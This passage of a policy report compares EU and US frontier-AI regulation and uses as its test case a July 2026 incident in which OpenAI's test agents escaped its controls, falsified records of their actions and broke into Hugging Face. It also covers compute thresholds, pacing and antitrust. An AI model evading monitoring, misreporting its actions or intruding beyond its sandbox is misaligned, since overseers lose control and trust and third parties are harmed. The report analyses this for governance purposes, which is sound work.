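The part of the Code closest to pacing is its acceptance decision, in which signatories promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. This is stricter in one respect than a rule about release, because it applies during development. But signatories judge the risks themselves, whereas under Amodei's plan an agency would set the thresholds and could stop a company that disagreed. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but its power to stop a training run in California is doubtful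 at best.

European rules also lag on AI self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most. The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies should tell the AI Office in their model reports when they are using one model to build another. The Office would learn that development was speeding up, but no rule requires a company to wait.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to be free to publish what they find, which would give the public more information than EU law does. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives under Articles 53 and 55. A European regulator could therefore learn about a break-in within five days, while the public might still hear of it first from the victim.

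## What American law requires, and one incident under both systems

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and its definition of such an incident may not cover a break-in like the attack on Hugging Face. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from passing more rules.

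### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

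Mistral expects to pass the revenue limit this year, but Large 4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of California's threshold. The law therefore probably does not cover Mistral for now.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

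Large frontier developers have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, summarising their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months
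- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

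Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company can violate the law by failing to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary safety policy partly enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is also hard to violate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited". The law gives the state no power to delay or block a model.

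In 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI models. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Senator McNerney's office. Private "independent verification organizations" with suitable expertise and credible methods will be able to assess models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in a legislative analysis, calls them "super-auditors" who could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

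These two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one, so a company can avoid outside checks without missing a deadline or paying a fine. The laws could matter more if California later required audits, because the state would already have a list of auditors and rules for their independence.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue limit. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out a remaining difference, the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York.

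The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's text of the amendment, starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. A company therefore has less to gain in New York than in California from leaving an alarm uninvestigated.

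New York is also creating an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years, naming their owners and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the text gives the office no power to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, such as hiding an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

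Illinois goes further on outside checks. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers will have to pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will also have to report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Repeat violations carry a separate penalty (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The attorney general presumably enforces the law, as in the two states whose laws it copies.

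Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reporting to verification. That is true of compliance, but an auditor could confirm that a company followed its written procedure for testing agents without judging whether the procedure was any good.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto one, since developers offer the same models everywhere, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate, because a company can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each rule. That would become harder if other states chose different definitions.

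### Federal orders, agreements and promises

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold the states later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Trump's orders put no comparable duty on developers. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created a task force at the Justice Department solely to contest the states' AI laws. The order also shuts states out of part of a federal broadband fund if their rules on AI are "onerous". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that a second order, on 29 September 2026, directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

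Federal testing depends on the companies' consent. In August 2024 the predecessor of the federal AI safety body, CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The testers can warn a company about a model, but they can't stop its release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

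1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The wording about hacking describes what went wrong in July. But Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method. It also doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company, although Amodei wrote that it advocated "similar steps" to his own proposal.

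Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Breaking it carries no penalty. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

The Accord might still gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised controls it didn't have might qualify. At the end of September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. It is unclear whether that inquiry covers the Accord or the summer's break-ins.

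### Pre-emption in December 2026

All three state laws still stand. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, because pre-emption requires a valid federal statute or a regulation based on one. The FTC is trying to find such a basis, and in July it voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would pre-empt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but no court has settled the question.

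Pressure on states has done more than legal arguments to block or weaken their AI laws. A frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent, but died after the White House told the state's Senate leader in February that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican author then unseated a state senator. Colorado weakened its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

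Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a milder version in which federal law would displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

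In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would displace only state rules that protect people less than the federal one. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, full pre-emption would apply it in every state. Under a floor, New York would keep its 72-hour deadline and California's would fall from 15 days to seven. Deadlines are easy to compare, but a court would have more trouble judging a state law with stricter audits but lower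 fines than the federal one.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a law that Trump opposed would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

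At a panel on 1 December, a technology lobbyist still wanted one consistent national standard, but the Utah bill's author objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The two systems side by side

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, binding across the EU; Code of Practice, voluntary | Statutes in California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois (from 2027); no federal statute |
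| Threshold | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate smaller models | Above 10^26 FLOP in California and New York; most duties also need revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before release | Notify the Commission; test the model, reduce its risks and secure it | Publish a framework and a transparency report |
| Duties for internal models | Disputed | Cover internal use in the framework; send risk summaries to the state |
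| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028; elsewhere, only disclosure of any outside role |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Power to block | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | No power to block a model as unsafe |
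| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

### The attack on Hugging Face under both systems

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. California's law and the AI Act's safety duties already applied. New York's law would not take effect for almost six months, and Governor Pritzker had signed the Illinois law only days earlier. The Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August.

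#### Duties before the attack

Under California law, OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer. It had to follow a framework that dealt with risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around oversight. The statute doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether a hacking test counts.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework. Restarting the tests two days after finding an administrator-level compromise could be a violation if OpenAI had committed to isolate dangerous tests or to investigate alarms, but perhaps not if it had committed only to measure a model's abilities and add safeguards before release. SB 53 itself doesn't require a secure sandbox.

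OpenAI had safety duties for the models it sold in Europe. But an unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack, and it is unclear whether the AI Act covered that model. On Huijts's narrower reading, the Act probably did not. If some of the agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the duties for that model applied.

#### Who had to be told, and when

California's 15-day rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the statute lists four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported here. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which most naturally means harm on the scale given in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack did little damage.

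The fourth kind fits better. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count. Each part of this definition is open to argument:

- **Deception.** Exploiting a flaw in a network control may not be deceptive. Falsifying records of what an agent did more plausibly is, and investigators found some of that.
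- **The exception for tests.** OpenAI built the test to measure hacking, so it could claim the exception. But the test was supposed to elicit attacks on practice targets. It wasn't supposed to elicit deception of OpenAI's own monitoring.
- **Greater risk.** The agents got past repaired defences and broke into another company, which suggests a serious danger. OpenAI could answer that the filters it had switched off for the test would normally be on.

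The European position is no clearer. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI had five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, and the attack looks like one. But the duty may not apply to an unreleased model.

If the attack was reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew enough:

| Date OpenAI knew enough | California (15 days) | EU Code (5 days) | New York's rule, if it had applied (72 hours) |
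|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff traced an alarm to the test | 12 July | 2 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: OpenAI found the compromise of its own system | 20 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July |

The last row is the safest one to use for the break-in, which hadn't happened on the two earlier dates. The earlier rows matter if the agents' escape from OpenAI's controls counts as a separate incident, which is also unclear. OpenAI may not have known on 5 July that a model was responsible, so the European time limit might not have started then.

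OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, but a public statement is not a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it is unclear whether OpenAI filed one. The public has no right to see these reports because the statute exempts them from the state's public-records law. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to tell the victim.

#### What the authorities could do

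If California's attorney general proved a violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about ten minutes, based on the lower estimate of its revenue, $50 billion a year.

The Commission's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion on the same revenue. But the attack happened before the Commission's power to fine began. The duties had already applied for almost a year when the attack happened, so the Commission might argue that it can punish an earlier breach, while OpenAI could object that the penalty was retroactive. A failure to report the attack would be easier to punish if it continued after 2 August. The Commission can also demand documents and require safeguards, but it can't withdraw a model that isn't for sale.

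Ordinary law might reach further. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alarm would probably be important evidence. Criminal law fits less well because the main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access without permission, and whose intention would count is unclear when agents broke in and no employee told them to.

### Where each system is stricter

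The EU is stricter than the American states about what a developer must do before selling a model. It requires testing and risk reduction, covers models trained with a tenth of the compute that the state laws set as their threshold, and can take a dangerous model off the market. The state laws mostly require a company to describe its precautions and follow them.

The states are stricter in a few other respects. California's duties for internal use are narrower than Europe's duties for marketed models, but they apply even if a company doesn't plan to sell anything. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than the Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach, but longer than its two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. From 2028 Illinois will require an outside audit by statute, whereas the EU's requirement comes from a voluntary code. California also makes companies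 publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare promises with conduct.

Large fines can deter even when regulators seldom impose them. On the figures above, the Commission's maximum fine is 1,500 times California's, so it would be the stronger deterrent unless the Commission were more than 1,500 times less likely than California to impose it. But if the AI Act doesn't cover an internal test, the expected fine under the Act for carelessness in that test is zero.

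The Commission has started with its mildest formal power, and California relies on its attorney general alone, who must first learn that an incident occurred. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must send legislators a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. A report with no incidents after this summer's events would suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies aren't reporting.

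California could come into conflict with Washington by enforcing SB 53, just as the Commission could by imposing a fine. If the state sued an AI company, the Justice Department's task force might respond by challenging the law in court.

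## Whether stricter rules would protect the leading companies

Europe has the strictest rules for selling a frontier model, but they have not obviously held Mistral back. Since the AI Act's safety duties took effect in August 2025, Mistral has trained its largest model and raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. This is weak evidence, because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026 and demand for a European supplier may have outweighed the cost of the rules. It does, however, concern the rules' effects, which are easier to test than companies' motives. Whether a rule would protect Anthropic and OpenAI depends on which companies would have to pay for it, which would have to wait and which would be exempt.

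### How regulation can protect incumbents

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry has few members with a lot at stake, so they organise, while its many customers each lose too little to fight back. According to Stigler, an industry can get subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, restrictions on substitutes, and fixed prices from the state. In September President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites Stigler's theory as an answer.

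Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The Board controlled routes and fares, and it could turn a newcomer away on the grounds that the existing airlines were enough. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety. After Congress began to dismantle the Board's controls in 1978, new airlines entered the market even though the safety rules remained. Amodei's outline would not let an agency reject a developer to protect existing ones, so it looks more like the FAA than the Board. But safety rules may also limit competition. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets, and the cost of getting an aircraft certified is probably one reason, though a smaller one than the cost of designing it.

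Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a different mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. The rivals have to charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price too. Suppose that a rule adds $1 to a leader's cost of serving each customer and $4 to its rivals' cost, and that the market price rises by $3. A leader with 100 million customers then gains

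100 million × ($3 − $1) = $200 million.

If customers can switch to a model that the rule doesn't affect, the price can't rise, and the same leader loses $100 million. Amodei's plan for compulsory embedded evaluators, which Il Foglio calls a classic case of raising rivals' costs, would be one only if the rule also applied to the cheap open-weight models that customers might use instead.

### What compliance would cost

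The simplest way stricter rules could protect the leading companies is by imposing a cost that is the same for every company. If each developer had to spend $10 million a year on evaluators, documentation and lawyers, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, which is close to Mistral's size. It would be about 0.015% for a company with $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter.

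Few estimates of what frontier rules cost have been published, but a rough calculation suggests that $10 million a year is reasonable. If five specialists, each costing $600,000 a year, take two months to examine a model, one examination costs about $500,000. Examining four models a year would cost $2 million, leaving $8 million for resident evaluators, extra security and legal work. Mistral could afford this, though the expense would be noticeable.

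Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is much larger, at $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of $65 billion but 20% of $1 billion. Some of the cost presumably reflects Anthropic's size, and a regulator would have no reason to make Mistral buy the same service. But a law that made Anthropic's practice the minimum standard would heavily favour Anthropic, even if the practice was excellent.

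Delay can cost more than paperwork. If Mistral's 4,000 processors stood idle for 90 days while a regulator examined a model, at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the cost would be

4,000 × 2,160 hours × $2.50 ≈ $22 million.

A company would normally use the machines for other work. It would lose more from customers choosing a competitor in the meantime, and this would hurt a company with only one leading model the most.

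Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly stresses the need to reduce hurdles for companies that aren't at the frontier. How much an exemption for such companies would help Mistral depends on where the cutoff is set.

### When the thresholds would catch Mistral

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

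A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for each token, which is 49 billion of the roughly one trillion in Mistral Large 4. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Large 4 would therefore reach the thresholds at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens, and

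10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 340 trillion tokens.

It is unclear how many tokens Mistral used to train Large 4. The earlier estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on processors and training time, would imply about 68 trillion. The Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and that amount would put Large 4 only just over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so the model is probably above the threshold, but not by enough to be sure. Mistral has the AI Act's full safety duties only if the model is above the threshold or the Commission designates it.

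The American threshold of 10^26 is much higher, but Mistral could reach it. The company would need about nine and a half months on the same 4,000 processors, or two months on about 19,000. At $2.50 an hour, the larger cluster would cost around $70 million, a small part of the €3 billion Mistral has just raised. Mistral also expects to pass the states' revenue limit this year. Its next generation of models could therefore bring it under the laws of California and New York, and probably Illinois, as a large frontier developer. The main unknown is how big a model Mistral plans to train.

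A fixed threshold written for the leading companies also covers more of their followers as time passes. Few models exceeded 10^25 FLOP when EU legislators chose that number, but training today's leading models reportedly takes about a hundred times as much compute. Legislators could avoid this by setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run. A tenth would be about 10^26 FLOP today.

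Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, objects to thresholds set near the frontier, and it has a reasonable economic case. Such a threshold exempts small companies until they are about to challenge the leaders, then imposes the whole cost at once. Something similar happens in France, where some labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms stop at 49.

Lowering the threshold would burden many more small companies, including some with no prospect of reaching the frontier. Duties that increased gradually with compute or revenue would be better. Even a sudden cost of 1% of revenue seems unlikely to stop a company that can afford a frontier training run, whereas a compulsory approval with no deadline might. Image models generally need far less compute than the largest language models, so Black Forest Labs is probably objecting to a cost it would face only after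 growing much larger.

### Whom pacing would slow

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The leading companies would reach that level first, and companies below it could continue at full speed. The Code reproduces a post, apparently by Amodei, that makes this the main defence against the entrenchment charge. According to the post, Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", hurting the leading laboratories' business and helping challengers, including open-weight developers.

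Whether challengers would catch up depends on how far behind they are and who has to slow down. Mozilla's estimate in September put the lag of open-weight models at a little over four months. If the leaders moved at half their present speed and everyone else continued as before, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after

4 ÷ (1 − ½) = 8 months.

If every developer moved at half speed, the followers would have the same distance to cover but would take twice as long:

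4 ÷ ½ = 8 months.

A slowdown for everyone would therefore double the time that the leaders stay ahead. Mensch's objection is correct for that kind of slowdown, but the post describes one that would not apply to everyone.

Amodei's published proposals mostly resemble the version in the post. The American Conservative quotes his September call for regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies", which would leave Mistral free to catch up. The capability thresholds in his November plan would have much the same effect, because a follower wouldn't face them until it reached the level where the leaders were already waiting. It would then need the same safeguards, but might be able to copy them more cheaply.

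These calculations probably make catching up look easier than it is. Mozilla compared released models, and the leaders have better ones that they haven't released, such as the research model behind most of July's attack. Followers also learn from the leaders' published methods and train their own models on the answers the leaders' models give, so slowing the leaders would also slow the followers to some extent.

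Amodei also wants to restrict chip exports to China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Those measures would hold back the developers of the strongest open-weight competitors. Townhall makes this point as a criticism, saying that the four-month gap "closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open".

The post is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in September that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". If pacing really left the followers unrestricted, Anthropic would lose some of its advantage over them.

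The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two racers and four variables: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In the "Subversion" outcome, the leader pauses while the other racer speeds up to take the lead. In the model, this ends when the racer behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it loses its supply of chips.

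The newspaper applies the model to China, but it seems to fit Mistral too. Mensch considers losing control of AI to be science fiction, so he has a strong reason to speed up if the Americans slow down. Slowing only the leading companies would then help competition but do less for safety, because a less cautious company might reach the same capabilities a few months later.

### The antitrust waiver

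Besides rules, Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can have some conversations about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suggests that companies might jointly limit the compute used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

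Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which means weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the risk depends on how companies design a pause:

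| What the companies do | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share details of attacks, flaws and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, output and plans |
| Decide separately to slow down | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger pauses | Higher, because the contracts may work like an agreement between competitors |
| Agree to stop developing or releasing models | Highest, because a court might treat the agreement as illegal per se |

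Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that relied on such sympathy would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss it caused.

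#### What officials and competitors say

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption along with a host of regulations. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws deal with dangerous products.

Other officials said that companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concrete concern. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. The article adds that the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development,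 output or release dates.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This weakens part of Amodei's case, since companies that can already discuss safety need a waiver mainly to agree on limits to development.

Clearer guidance would still help the companies. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared. New guidelines would be of limited help because they would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

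Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that the exemption would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Sharing information about data extraction would protect the laboratories' commercial secrets as well as the public. None of the listed topics covers an agreement about the pace of AI development.

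#### European competition law

An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, which can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development", which comes close to describing pacing. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs, and leaves real competition in place.

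Two older cases suggest which safety agreements between AI companies the Commission might allow. In 1999 it allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because the agreement saved energy and the makers still competed in other ways. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A promise to release no model without a certain safeguard looks more like the washing-machine agreement, while a promise to hold a better model back for six months looks more like the diesel one. The AI companies could argue, though, that they were delaying something dangerous, whereas the carmakers had held back something useful.

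Huijts draws a similar line between cooperation on safety and coordination that limits output or protects incumbents. Many kinds of cooperation fall between the two. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), a law review article, examined whether fourteen forms of cooperation on AI conflict with EU law and suggested ways to reduce any conflicts it found.

### The cartel charge

The American Conservative argues that a joint slowdown would let Anthropic and OpenAI cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. Their losses may give them a reason to want this. Townhall says that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and that OpenAI is on course to lose about $14 billion this year.

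The American Conservative also offers two historical parallels. During the Great Depression, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, so an exemption for small companies doesn't prove a scheme is harmless. Earlier, railway companies had lobbied for a rule requiring them to publish their rates, which stopped cartel members from secretly undercutting one another. Embedded evaluators could do the same for a slowdown by revealing which company was training faster than it had promised.

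Felstead, who wants safety cooperation to succeed, describes the same difficulty. A pause works only if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish those that break it. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove an illegal agreement. No one can therefore tell from the presence of evaluators whether a pause is for safety or profit.

The charge is weakest on one point, which is that a cartel also has to stop outsiders from supplying its customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to go at half speed while developers of open-weight models continued at full speed, their four-month lead could be gone in eight months. They would save money on training but could no longer justify charging more than their competitors. The waiver would protect them for long only if other rules slowed those competitors too. Ferguson's criticism is more accurate because he objects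 to combining the waiver with such rules. He said companies seeking both were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

The companies could also influence the rules by helping to write them. As aicentral points out, a laboratory that helps to set a safety threshold has some say over when a competitor's model can pass it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver. His objection is valid even though Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of this problem would disappear if a public agency set the threshold and smaller developers could challenge it.

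The post in The Code offers a broader defence, arguing that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation because better models need ever more computing power. Open weights help only a little, since they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. This is a fair reply to people who expect an unregulated market to stay competitive, but it doesn't show that pacing would spread power more widely.

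Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race among a few unrestrained companies could produce the worst outcomes, and even that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to hold the safety talks.

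## What the companies have lobbied for and what restraint has cost them

Hanley and Rao's word "ruse" is a claim about motive, which outsiders can't observe. They can observe conduct, and four kinds of conduct would be hard to keep up for a company that used safety talk only to sell products or hold back competitors:

- It supports rules that would bind it too. This proves little if the company already does what the rule requires.
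- It accepts losses that outsiders can measure.
- It held its view before the view was profitable.
- It says the same things in private as in public.

The same tests apply to Mistral, whose professed beliefs are that the extreme risks are science fiction and that Europe needs independent suppliers.

Altman's and Amodei's records suggest that their concern about AI predates their companies. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. He also says, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. That is his own account, but Vox's *The $1 billion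 gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that only users Anthropic had approved could try the first Claude. Mensch made most of his public statements on AI danger after he co-founded Mistral, so there are few earlier ones to compare them with.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

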